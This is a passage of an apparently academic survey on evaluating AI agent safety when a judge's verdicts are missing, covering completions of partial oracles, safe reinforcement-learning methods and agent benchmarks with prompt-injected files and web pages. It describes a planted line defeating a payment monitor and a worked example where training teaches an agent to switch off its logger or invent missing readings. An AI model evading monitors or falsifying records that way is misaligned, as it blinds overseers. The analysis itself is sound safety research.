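Using more of the history reduced false alarms but created a new weakness. When the rule allowed payments to payees already in the account data, it fired on 24% of harmless banking runs, down from 44%, and caught 70.0% of successful attacks, down from 79.2%. An attacker could then plant one line that made a new payee look familiar, which defeated the check in 94% of the flagged runs. When the rule accepted a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made, it stopped all the planted lines tested, with no loss of detection.

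Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, proposes that monitors use language models that have learned from past runs to predict likely continuations of a trace or fill gaps in it. For example, a model trained on driving logs might predict that a car will brake when a pedestrian is near a crossing, which would let the monitor estimate the risk of a violation earlier. If the predictions were unreliable, the monitor would discard them and return to its ordinary semantics. Ferrando presents this as a research agenda and reports no experiments.

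A definite verdict based on a prediction may turn out to be wrong, because the history may not continue as predicted. A monitor could avoid this by using predictions only for warnings and using LTL₃ for definite verdicts. Ferrando's fallback offers less protection, because it works only if something detects that a plausible prediction is unreliable.

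## Choosing and training a policy when verdicts are missing

So far, the policy has been fixed before anyone judges it. When developers use the verdicts to choose or train a policy, how they treat unknown histories also affects the agent's behavior.

### What each completion selects for

Suppose a developer must choose between two policies. Policy X causes a confirmed catastrophe in 4% of runs, and the judge classifies all of its other runs as safe. Policy Y has no confirmed catastrophes, but the verdict is unknown for half of its runs.

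| Policy | Confirmed catastrophes | Unknown runs | Optimistic risk | Pessimistic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4% | 0% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Y | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

Y is safer than X only if fewer than 8% of Y's unknown runs are catastrophes. A developer who minimizes the optimistic risk picks Y without checking this, because the optimistic risk counts every unknown run as safe.

Training strengthens this effect because it can change which runs have unknown verdicts. Suppose an agent that repairs pumps can work carefully or fast, and can leave the logger on or switch it off. Fast work ends in a catastrophe 20% of the time. The agent earns the reward for the job, or −1 if the verdict is "catastrophe".

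| Way of working | Reward for the job | Average score, optimistic | Average score, pessimistic | Average score if every verdict were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, logger on | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fast, logger on | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fast, logger off | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |

Optimistic training teaches the agent to switch off the logger and work fast. It also invalidates earlier estimates of how many unknown runs are catastrophes. If loggers used to fail at random during careful work, an audit before training would have found no catastrophes among the unknown runs, but after training one in five is a catastrophe.

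Pessimistic training avoids this, but it treats an unknown run as being as bad as a confirmed catastrophe. A policy with 10% unknown runs and no confirmed catastrophes then ranks below one with 9% confirmed catastrophes and no unknowns. If only one in a hundred of the unknown runs is a catastrophe, the higher-ranked policy causes catastrophes 90 times as often. Pessimistic training also rewards the agent for turning unknown runs into runs judged safe, which it can do by keeping better records or inventing the missing readings.

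Training against the worst admissible completion raises a different problem. The two policies described earlier each cut off a different district in 8% of runs. Neither passes at a threshold of 0.05, but a coin toss between them does. No fixed score for each history can make the coin toss the uniquely best choice, because its average score is the average of the two policies' scores, so at least one of them scores as well or better.

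*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result. In its example, an agent has two actions, and separate limits allow it to take each one at most half the time. The only safe policy picks each action with probability one half. Any reward function that makes this policy optimal must score both actions equally, so always taking the same action is also optimal, although it breaks a limit. The developer therefore has to impose the limits as constraints instead of encoding them in the reward.

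### When no policy passes

Under the pessimistic completion, there may be no safe policy, since a logger that fails often enough makes every policy count as unsafe. The problem is worse if the policy must be safe in every possible environment. Christiano assumes that such a policy exists, but as explained earlier, this is false if the oracle judges only observations. With a partial oracle and the pessimistic completion, a single observation sequence with an unknown verdict is enough to make the assumption false, since some environment produces that sequence whatever the agent does.

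For runs of a fixed length, we can find out whether a safe policy exists by working backwards. Call a complete history *defensible* if the chosen completion counts it as safe. A prefix h is defensible if the agent has some action a after which every possible observation o leads to a defensible history or prefix:

$$h \text{ is defensible} \iff \exists a\;\forall o:\; hao \text{ is defensible}$$

A policy that is safe in every environment exists exactly when the empty prefix (the history before the run begins) is defensible. Suppose the judge returns "unknown" whenever the pressure sensor fails. An environment can make the sensor fail on the first day, so the empty prefix is not defensible under the pessimistic completion.

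One remedy is to judge actions as well as outcomes. If the judge returns "unknown" only when the agent operates a valve while the sensor has failed, the agent can avoid this verdict by leaving the valves alone. The drawback, as in Christiano's model, is a narrower standard of safety, because the judge must count a run as safe even if a pipe bursts while the agent waits.

The same difficulty arises in robot exploration when an action's outcome is unknown. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019), a robot may take an action only if every outcome consistent with its knowledge is safe. It narrows down the outcomes by assuming that the same action has similar results in similar states. Each observed move then limits the new outcome to a region around a known point, and the outcome must lie where all these regions overlap.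 The algorithm adds a state to the safe set if some action there can lead only to states already in the set. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot never enters an unsafe state, but they have to assume an initial safe set with known routes between its states, because the robot could not otherwise justify its first move.

Another remedy is to compare the agent with a default policy π₀, such as the procedure that human operators follow now. The agent passes if its risk exceeds the default's by at most some margin δ under every admissible completion:

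$$\max_{C \in \mathcal{A}} \big[R_C(\pi)-R_C(\pi_0)\big] \;\le\; \delta$$

Unknown histories cancel out when both policies produce them equally often. Suppose the sensor fails on the first day in 2% of runs, and the operators respond by closing nothing and calling an engineer. If the agent does the same, these runs add nothing to the difference. If it does something else, it produces different histories, and without known links the worst completion counts all of them as catastrophes and all of the operators' as safe. That adds 0.02 to the difference. The test therefore pushes the agent to copy the default wherever verdicts are missing, and passing it guarantees little if the default is dangerous.

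The developer can also obtain more verdicts. To pass at a threshold of 0.05 under the pessimistic completion, policy Y needs "safe" verdicts on unknown histories that make up at least 45% of its runs. Obtaining them one at a time takes a lot of work if there are many histories, so it helps to find information that settles several cases at once, such as a street map.

### Training with three labels

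Christiano also describes a training procedure for an oracle with two verdicts. Before each real episode, the developers search all possible environments for one in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript. If they find one, they add the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the agent and search again. The real episode starts only when the search finds nothing. If the agent is a competent learner, the search must eventually find nothing, because the number of transcripts added is at most the time the agent needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

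Suppose the oracle may also answer "unknown", and the search for the water agent finds three transcripts:

| Transcript | Oracle's label | Optimistic completion | Pessimistic completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm reports germs, and the agent adds a poisonous dose of chlorine | Catastrophe | Add with reward −1 | Add with reward −1 |
| A pipe leaks, and the agent cuts off the north for a week | ? | Ignore | Add with reward −1 |
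| The logger dies, and the agent continues its repairs | ? | Ignore | Add with reward −1 |

Under the optimistic completion, the search ends once the agent learns not to overdose the water. Christiano's convergence argument still applies, because the optimistic completion is a total judge that some policy can satisfy. But the agent will still cut off the north, and nothing in its training discourages this.

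Under the pessimistic completion, the agent also learns not to cut off the north. It may then respond to a dead logger by stopping work, but the oracle labels that transcript "unknown" too. If every response to a dead logger gets this label, the search always finds another transcript to add, and the first real episode never starts. The convergence argument then fails because it requires some policy that avoids every penalized transcript.

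Using all the admissible completions is as strict as using the pessimistic one when the risk threshold is zero, as it is in Christiano's model, which tolerates no catastrophes. At this threshold, supervaluational safety requires that a policy never produce a history that *any* admissible completion counts as a catastrophe. In the water network, the agent must avoid both outages, even though only one of them can be a catastrophe. This link between the outages becomes useful only when someone obtains a verdict. If a map shows that the hospital is in the south, the developers can remove the penalty for cutting off the north and add one for cutting off the south, even if the search has not yet found a transcript of that outage.

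Searching every environment takes exponential time, so Christiano suggests training an adversary to play the environment. The adversary gets +1 for a catastrophic transcript and −1 for any other, and the real episode starts only after it has lost a fixed number of games in a row. Unknown transcripts distort this game whichever reward they get. If the adversary gets −1 for them, it learns to avoid situations that the oracle cannot judge, so the agent gets little practice in them. If it gets +1, the easiest way to win is to kill the logger every time, and the training data then consists mostly of episodes with a killed logger instead of poisonings.

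During training, the developers could instead send transcripts with unknown verdicts to a slower, better-informed oracle. The transcripts that the adversary finds are worth sending. If the logger failed and no oracle can recover the evidence, the developers would still have to change the judge or the default behavior.

### Learning from a set of candidate judges

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that asks a judge for verdicts while keeping the agent safe. The judge labels state-action pairs as safe or unsafe. SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety functions that includes the true one, and after each label it discards the candidates inconsistent with that label. It permits a policy only if every remaining candidate classifies all the policy's actions as safe.

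For example, the candidates might be the 11 ways, described earlier, of dividing outages of one to ten days into safe and catastrophic ones. At first, the agent must not cause any outage, because one candidate counts even a one-day outage as a catastrophe. The table shows what happens if the true limit is four days.

| Label bought | Answer | Shortest catastrophic outage, according to the remaining candidates | Longest permitted outage |
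|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 10 days, or none | None |
| 5 days | Unsafe | 1 to 5 days | None |
| 3 days | Safe | 4 or 5 days | 3 days |
| 4 days | Unsafe | 4 days | 3 days |

The oracle can label any action in a state the agent has already observed, so the agent doesn't need to cause an outage to get a label for it. The oracle answers between episodes, so nobody has to watch the agent in real time.

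This is supervaluational safety with a shrinking set of completions. Each candidate f defines a total judge of histories, which returns "catastrophe" if f classifies any step as unsafe. The judges from the remaining candidates are the admissible completions. A permitted policy has zero risk under all of them, so it is supervaluationally safe at a threshold of zero. The algorithm's rule is slightly stricter, because it also covers states that the policy never reaches. A new label can only remove completions, so a permitted policy stays permitted and other policies may become permitted.

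While collecting labels, SABRE replaces the agent's ordinary reward with one for visiting states where the candidates disagree about some action, and restricts the agent to policies that every candidate allows. It then requests labels for the disputed actions in those states. Once labelling ends, it looks for the allowed policy with the highest ordinary reward. The agent could instead pursue its ordinary reward throughout and request labels whenever it reached a disputed state, but Bennett and colleagues object that this does nothing deliberate to reduce the disagreement and gives little control over the number of labels.

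The agent never takes an unsafe action during or after training, and this holds with certainty. With high probability, the final policy also earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy. The number of episodes grows at least like H⁴/η and the number of labels grows like H² log(1/η), where η is the allowed shortfall in reward and H is the number of steps in an episode. These expressions omit further logarithms and measures of the problem's complexity. Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the first expression by 100 and the second by only three.

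In a small experiment with four actions and five steps per episode, the agent earned close to the highest possible reward within 7,000 episodes. It took no unsafe actions and needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard learning algorithm without safety rules reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions.

The safety guarantee depends on two assumptions. The true safety function must be among the candidates, and the developers must know at least one safe policy, such as "don't move" for a cleaning robot. The known policy ensures that the permitted set is never empty. The first assumption is harder to check. Suppose a three-day outage is harmless in winter but deadly in a heatwave, and none of the candidates takes the weather into account. A single "safe" label from the winter would then permit a catastrophe in the summer. Bennett and colleagues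 call this dependence on their assumptions a major limitation. The guarantee of a high reward also assumes, among other things, that the learning algorithm can optimize any reward within a given set of policies.

The oracle must also answer every question. If it replies "unknown" because "catastrophe" is vague, the candidates that disagree about the case all remain, and the agent avoids the disputed action indefinitely.

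### Learning limits from safe behavior

Evaluators sometimes have examples of safe behavior but no verdicts on other behavior. Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, starts from policies known to be safe and infers which others must be safe. It assumes that safety means keeping certain quantities below fixed limits on average. Evaluators don't need to know the limits or the goals of the people who demonstrated the policies.

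Suppose three operators of the water network obey the same unknown limits on outages. Their average monthly outages, in hours for the north and south, are (2, 2), (6, 2) and (2, 6). Any mixture of safe policies is safe, since its average outages lie between theirs. Every policy whose average outages fall in the triangle with these three corners is therefore safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that no policy outside the triangle can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because each one violates some set of limits that all three operators obey.

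To show that a policy is unsafe, the method needs stronger assumptions. Each operator must have done as well as the limits allowed by their own goals, which must also be a weighted sum of the measured quantities. And no operator may be indifferent between all the demonstrated policies. Three new policies then get three different verdicts:

| Average monthly outage (north, south) | Verdict | Reason |
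|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) hours | Safe | It is a mixture of the three demonstrated policies |
| (8, 1) hours | Unsafe | The operator at (6, 2) would have preferred it to their own policy |
| (5, 5) hours | Undecided | Some limits that fit the demonstrations allow it and others forbid it |

The second verdict follows because (6, 2) is a weighted average of (8, 1) and the other two demonstrations. If the operator who chose (6, 2) finds it at least as good as the other two demonstrations, and better than one of them, then (8, 1) must be better still. That operator didn't choose (8, 1), so the limits must forbid it. Lindner and colleagues prove that the unsafe set, like the safe one, is as large as the evidence allows. They suggest using the undecided policies to choose which questions to ask next.

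If evaluators estimate the averages from a few runs, each corner of the triangle becomes a region. A policy is then certain to be safe only if it lies inside every triangle with one corner in each region. When the regions are large, the safe set can again be empty. In driving simulations, CoCoRL's optimizer sometimes failed to find a policy inside a small safe set. The researchers then used a default controller that stopped before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward.

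### Asking for help before acting

An agent that learns from its own catastrophes learns too late to prevent them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that never receives a verdict. At each step, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent cannot observe. It can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.999 and the regret is 0.01, the agent avoids it with probability 0.989.

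Their first theorem shows that if the fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question falls towards zero as the run gets longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into sections, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the others. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous.

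The small dangers add up. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the sections never get a question. If the agent guesses wrong half the time in those sections, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. In the proof's construction, when the danger has slope 1, each mistake has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

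The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Both the regret and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks for help then approach zero as the run gets longer. The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action, and asks for help if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the predicted action. Mistakes are rare because the algorithm learns to predict the mentor, and each one is small because it asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

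Both theorems assume *local generalization*: replacing the mentor's action in situation x with the mentor's action for situation x′ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between x and x′. This assumption links unknown cases, as does the rule that a longer outage is at least as bad as a shorter one. Since the agent never observes the true probabilities, its behavior cannot depend on them, and the guarantee holds for every assignment of probabilities that satisfies the assumption. The guarantee resembles supervaluational safety in this respect, though it limits the agent's risk relative to the mentor's.

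The link depends on how the agent represents situations. If a tumor becomes much more dangerous above 3 mm, a representation that places 3 mm and 3.1 mm close together violates the assumption.

Regret and the frequency of questions also rise steeply with n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ over T steps, and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. For a million steps, these expressions equal 0.01 and 10% when n is 1, but 0.52 and 72% when n is 10. They are rates rather than predictions, but they suggest that an agent in a complicated world would need help for a very long time.

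*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where actions have permanent effects. In the paper's example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and no agent can tell which is which without help. With a mentor and similar assumptions, the paper's agent earns an average reward per step that approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The agent never returns to its starting point, and there can be infinitely many states.

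*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves an earlier guarantee of this kind for an agent that sometimes lets an advisor act in its place. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment, and a subroutine decides which actions to delegate. The proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, but the agent can outperform its advisor. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent approaches the best possible reward as long as the advisor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. An operator who chose at random among safe repairs would meet this condition.

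All three guarantees depend on the mentor or advisor. A mentor who doesn't know where the hospital is may cut off access to it, and an agent that copies this mistake incurs no regret. An advisor who takes only safe actions may not exist if a catastrophe is already approaching and every delay is dangerous.

### When the agent's own beliefs give out

The agent itself may be unable to predict part of its future. Wyeth and Hutter ask how such an agent should value its options. If the probability missing from its predictions represents ignorance rather than a chance of death, its beliefs ν correspond to a whole set of probability distributions, one for each way of spreading that probability over the possible continuations. They study a rule called the *Choquet integral*, which values a policy by its lowest expected utility over this set:

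$$\oint u\,d\nu \;=\; \min_{p \,\in\, \text{Core}(\nu)} \int u\,dp$$

Here u is the utility of each history, and Core(ν) is the set of distributions. The rule treats each break in the agent's beliefs as if the worst possible continuation followed.

Suppose the utility is 1 for a safe history and 0 for a catastrophe, and a catastrophe remains possible wherever the agent has no prediction. If the agent predicts a catastrophe with probability p and has no prediction with probability u, the policy's value is 1 − (p + u), so maximizing it means minimizing the pessimistic risk, p + u. This rule, unlike a threshold test, always ranks the available policies, even when none is acceptable. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility is continuous, which roughly means that more distant events matter less and less. A judge with a fixed horizon satisfies this condition.

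The rule also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate the agent's beliefs and utilities from below, it can also approximate the policy's value from below. This is not always possible if the missing probability counts as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless say that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

The worst continuation also depends on which outcomes the model contains. In one example, an agent chooses action 1 or 2 at each step and earns a reward of 1 or 2 respectively, with later rewards counting for less. Each time it chooses action 2, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before it receives the reward. If the end means death and no further reward, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth ⅔.

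Under the Choquet integral, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, because the model contains no reward of 0. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, and an agent meant to be pessimistic prefers the action that may kill it. To prevent this, its designers would have to include a reward of 0 among the possible outcomes.

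## How evaluations of AI agents treat inconclusive runs

Tests of language-model agents usually report a single figure, such as the share of runs in which the agent did something unsafe. If the judge could not settle some runs, that figure depends on how the evaluators counted them. In most cases, deciding how to count them amounts to choosing a completion, though the researchers below do not call it that.

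### A benchmark with three verdicts

*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks such as compiling a staff manual. Each of the 328 test cases contains a harmful instruction, for example in a file or web page that the agent has to read. The study combined five language models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. Each of the 20 combinations attempted every case once, for a total of 6,560 runs.

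For each case, the researchers listed the signs of unsafe behavior in advance, such as a protected name in the finished manual. After the run, a program looks for these signs in the agent's messages, tool calls and files, and in the records of the mail and web services it used. If the program finds one, it labels the run "unsafe" even if there are gaps in the other records, as in strong Kleene logic. If it finds none, it checks whether the records are good enough to support a verdict of "safe", and otherwise returns "inconclusive".

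| Verdict | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,461 | 68.0% |
| Safe | 1,971 | 30.0% |
| Inconclusive | 128 | 2.0% |

The benchmark's attack success rate, the number of unsafe runs divided by the number of all runs, is 68.0%. This is the risk under the optimistic completion. The pessimistic completion gives 70.0%, so the risk interval is only two percentage points wide. The safe handling rate, 22.2%, is the share of conclusive runs in which the agent met the harmful instruction without acting on it, or recognized it and protected against it. Its denominator leaves out the 128 inconclusive runs, which the attack success rate includes. If the safe handling rate covered all runs, it would lie between 21.8% and 23.7%.

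Two percentage points hardly matter when two thirds of all runs are unsafe, but the inconclusive runs are unevenly spread: one combination had none, and another had 22 out of 328. The table shows three harnesses running the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus.

| Harness | Unsafe runs | Inconclusive runs | Optimistic risk | Pessimistic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 152 | 22 | 46.3% | 53.0% |
| OpenClaw | 152 | 9 | 46.3% | 49.1% |
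| Hermes | 168 | 1 | 51.2% | 51.5% |

Claude Code ties with OpenClaw on attack success rate and beats Hermes by five points, but it comes last under the pessimistic completion. OpenClaw had fewer unsafe runs than Hermes under every completion, so their order doesn't depend on how the unknown runs are resolved.

### What the inconclusive runs were like

All 128 inconclusive runs came from missing evidence or technical failures. In 97 of them, the system failed to export the agent's output files. The agent's turn failed in 14, the session record was missing in 9, and the agent's tools were unavailable in 8.

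The inconclusive runs are not a random sample. Agents finished the task in 97% of unsafe runs and 91% of safe ones, but in only 11 of the 128 inconclusive runs. Among runs with a definite verdict, 40% of the unfinished ones were unsafe, compared with 71% of the finished ones. If the inconclusive runs followed the same pattern, about 54 of them were unsafe and the overall unsafe rate is 68.8%. Leaving them out gives 69.4%, the same rate as if about 89 of them were unsafe.

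The estimate of 54 could still be too low. For harms such as leaking data, the judge often looks for evidence in the agent's output, so a failed export can remove the file that would have shown the harm.

Two details of the design affect how many runs end up inconclusive. First, for some harms, including attempts to gain extra system privileges, the attempt alone counts as unsafe even if the system blocks it. This removes one possible source of unknown verdicts, because the judge doesn't need to know whether the attempt succeeded. Second, when the researchers resume an interrupted batch, the software keeps an earlier record only if its verdict is conclusive. Running a case again produces a new history, and the verdict on it doesn't show whether the old one was unsafe. Repeating every inconclusive run until it produced a verdict would eliminate the unknowns, but the result would be much the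 same as dropping those runs.

Zhou and colleagues also report a conditional rate of 75.8%, which leaves out the inconclusive runs and 543 safe runs with no confirmed contact with the harmful instruction. An agent that never opens the relevant file is safe in that run, but the run is not evidence of how it would respond to the instruction. The agent bypassed the material in 489 of the 543 runs, and whether it had contact with the material in the other 54 is unknown. The conditional rate lies between 73.5% and 76.3%, depending on how those 54 runs and the 128 inconclusive ones are classified. Sampling error is larger, with a 95% interval from 72.1% to 79.5% when the researchers repeatedly resampled the 76 office tasks behind the cases.

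### Strict and lenient labels

The verdict can also be inconclusive when the record is complete, because people disagree about what counts as unsafe. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASSEBench, a set of 2,293 agent records for testing automated judges, of which 817 concern security against deliberate attacks and 1,476 concern safety more generally. Human experts labeled each record safe or unsafe. They also flagged it as ambiguous if the harm was borderline, if reasonable annotators could disagree, or if the log did not show what the agent intended or caused. The flag therefore covers both vagueness and missing evidence.

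The annotators then rejudged the ambiguous safety records under two standards. The strict standard counts a record as unsafe if the agent's behavior could lead to harm under any plausible interpretation. The lenient standard counts it as safe unless the record contains clear and direct evidence of significant harm, malicious intent or a broken safety rule. In one example, a user wants to get around a filter that blocks pirated films. The agent refuses to provide links but explains what VPNs and the Tor browser do. The record is unsafe under the strict standard and safe under the lenient one.

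| Labels | Unsafe records out of 1,476 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 575 | 39.0% |
| Original | 806 | 54.6% |
| Strict | 835 | 56.6% |

The strict standard produces 260 more unsafe labels than the lenient one. Both are completions of a judge that returns "unknown" on the ambiguous records, but they may not be the most extreme completions, because the strict standard still labels an ambiguous record safe if no plausible interpretation makes it harmful. The original labels are much closer to the strict ones, so the experts mostly chose "unsafe" when in doubt during the first labeling.

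In this collection, the choice between the strict and lenient standards greatly affects the results for agents that control devices but barely affects those for financial agents. For device control, 89 of 113 records are unsafe under the strict standard and only 37 under the lenient one. For financial operations, the figures are 47 and 46 out of 71.

These figures don't show how often experts disagree about ordinary runs, because Luo and colleagues deliberately kept ambiguous safety records when selecting the collection and had already removed runs that crashed or timed out. The security records give a better indication, since they were selected without favoring ambiguous cases. On those records, a single human annotator agreed with the final label 94.3% of the time on average.

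The choice of standard also changes which automated judge looks best. The table gives the accuracy of three language models from 2024 and 2025, first on their own and then with the AgentAuditor method.

| Judge | Strict, alone | Lenient, alone | Strict, with AgentAuditor | Lenient, with AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 74.1% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 93.8% |
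| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.0% | 82.6% | 91.3% | 91.4% |

Of the three models used on their own, Claude is the most accurate under the strict standard and the least accurate under the lenient one. It flagged every record labeled unsafe under the strict standard, but about 40% of its alarms were false under the lenient one. Under the lenient standard, all of Gemini's alarms were correct, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe records. A low score can therefore mean that the model's threshold for unsafe behavior differs from that of the people who labeled the data, even if the model correctly identified what the agent did.

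AgentAuditor narrows this gap by giving the judge examples. It selects 72 representative records, tells the model their correct labels and has it write out the reasoning behind each label. When the model judges a new record, it sees the three most relevant examples. Since the labels follow the chosen standard, the examples teach the model that standard. Gemini's accuracy under the two standards differed by almost 15 points without the examples and by less than 0.1 with them. No extra log entry would settle the VPN case, but once evaluators choose the strict or lenient standard, a judge can apply it consistently.

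### Dropping the unresolved runs

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, studied skills, which are reusable written instructions that help agents with legitimate work. They gave five models harmful requests with and without skills, on three benchmarks. On average, the skills raised the models' accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points. The skills also raised the unsafe action rate, the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one forbidden action, by 10.3 points.

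Simple checks detect violations that are visible in the tool calls or their results, and a language model judges the rest. If any action is a confirmed violation, the run counts as unsafe even if the judge could not settle the others. If no violation is confirmed and some judgment remains unresolved, the researchers leave the run out of the denominator, which assumes that verdicts are missing at random.

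LPS-Bench, a benchmark for agents that operate computers, contributes 65 harmful requests. For Nemotron-30B, the published rates fit 55 evaluated runs without skills and 51 with them, assuming that the unsafe action rate and the rate of completed harmful tasks share a denominator. The other runs may have had unresolved judgments or failed for another reason. The table shows the results if those runs count as unknown.

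| Treatment of the missing runs | Without skills | With skills | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped, as published | 65.5% | 66.7% | +1.2 |
| Counted as safe | 55.4% | 52.3% | −3.1 |
| Counted as unsafe | 70.8% | 73.8% | +3.1 |

The skills make this model look more dangerous under two treatments of inconclusive runs and less dangerous under the third. The completion can also differ between the two conditions, since they produce different histories. The change could therefore be anywhere from −18.5 to +18.5 points, with the extremes occurring if the missing runs were all unsafe in one condition and all safe in the other. This result alone does not establish whether the skills make the model more or less dangerous.

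The results for Qwen3-30B support the paper's main finding more firmly because they account for all 316 harmful requests across the three benchmarks. The model's unsafe runs rose from 165 without skills to 204 with them, and this increase doesn't depend on how inconclusive runs are classified.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a guard that checks each action before the agent carries it out. If the guard returns an invalid answer, crashes or runs out of time, it blocks the action and ends the run. The paper thus uses the pessimistic completion to control the agent but drops unresolved runs when measuring it. Blocking is reasonable for a guard because an action may be irreversible. In experiments with Qwen3-30B, the guard cut the unsafe action rate by 24 to 46 points but also reduced accuracy on harmless tasks by 3 to 8 points. The lost accuracy includes every harmless task that the guard stopped,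 whether through a wrong judgment or an error.

### When the judge fails to answer

*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compares five automated judges on 5,219 agent records from four collections. Four are language models that write out their reasoning. The fifth, JEV, chooses from fixed answers and gives a probability for each. All five answer a question about the agent's safety with "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient evidence", and the language models are told that missing evidence proves neither safety nor wrongdoing.

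The reported results do not use this third answer. Each judge also gives a risk score from 1 to 5, and the researchers count a record as unsafe if its score is at least 3. A score of 3 covers both limited but concrete risk and important evidence that "remains genuinely conflicted". Conflicting evidence therefore counts as unsafe, as it would under the pessimistic completion. An evaluator who wants to keep the unknown verdict must separate the two meanings of score 3 or use the answer to the safety question.

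JEV returned a valid verdict for 95.5% of the records, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for only 58.8%. In all four collections, DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned valid verdicts more often for safe records than for unsafe ones. In ATBench500, where half of the 500 records are unsafe, it returned them for 54.0% of the safe records but only 6.4% of the unsafe ones.

The table shows what an evaluator would conclude about ATBench500 from three of the judges. According to the benchmark's labels, the true share of unsafe records is 50%.

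| Judge | Valid verdicts | Records judged unsafe | Unsafe share if missing verdicts are dropped | Risk interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 491 | 271 | 55.2% | 54.2% to 56.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 418 | 145 | 34.7% | 29.0% to 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 151 | 14 | 9.3% | 2.8% to 72.6% |

Dropping the missing verdicts makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimate of the share of unsafe records far too low, although 98.7% of the verdicts it returned were correct. Its risk interval contains the true share but is too wide to be very useful. The intervals from JEV and GLM-5.2 are narrower, but both miss the true share. JEV judged 30 safe records to be unsafe, and GLM-5.2 judged 41 unsafe records to be safe. The risk interval accounts only for missing verdicts, not wrong ones, so a judge that seldom abstains can produce a narrow interval that misses the true share.

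Wang and Gao also report the share of all records that each judge classified correctly, counting a missing verdict as a mistake. By this measure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 29.8% on ATBench500 instead of 98.7%. The lower figure is more useful to someone who needs a verdict on every record. Someone who can send unanswered records to a human can use both figures to see how reliable the judge's answers are and what share of the records the human would have to review.

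The paper suggests such a division of labor, with JEV screening all records and a slower judge reviewing the ones JEV flags. JEV's median response time is about one second, compared with 33 seconds for GLM-5.2, and its estimated cost per verdict is about 76 times lower. However, in MCPHunt, the largest of the four collections, JEV missed 238 of the 769 unsafe records on which it gave a verdict. The slower judge could not catch any of these unless the evaluators also sent it some records that JEV had passed.

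### What more evidence changes

A judge that sees more of a run can settle more cases and correct definite verdicts that were wrong. Zhou and colleagues sorted the evidence for each unsafe verdict by the stage of the run in which it appeared. In 818 of the 4,461 unsafe runs, they found no evidence in the agent's final answer or the files it delivered. The agent had finished its task in 810 of these, so a judge that looked only at the finished work could easily have called them safe. The harm was often in a tool call, a message to an outside service or a changed file.

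The count of 818 unsafe runs with no evidence in the final result depends on sorting rules that nobody has checked against blinded human judgments. A stricter rule for what counts as evidence raises the count to 2,962. With either count, the narrower judge should return "unknown" when it doesn't have the tool calls. If it returns "safe" instead, the true risk can be higher than its pessimistic bound.

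Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between outcomes and actions. Fifty runs of Qwen3-30B that were safe without skills became unsafe with them. In 24 of these runs, the agent carried out a forbidden action but did not achieve the harmful goal. A judge that checked only whether the agent had achieved the goal would have missed all 24.

More evidence can also bias a judge. In the same study, the language-model judge received the request, the agent's actions and their results, but not the skills or whether the run belonged to the group that had them. Knowing the group could have biased it toward finding violations in those runs. A verdict that relies on more records is also more likely to be missing one, as the 97 failed file exports in the office tests show. It helps to decide in advance which records a verdict needs. In those tests, a missing record makes a run inconclusive only if the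 judge has found no unsafe behavior and needs that record to rule it out.

### From common harms to catastrophes

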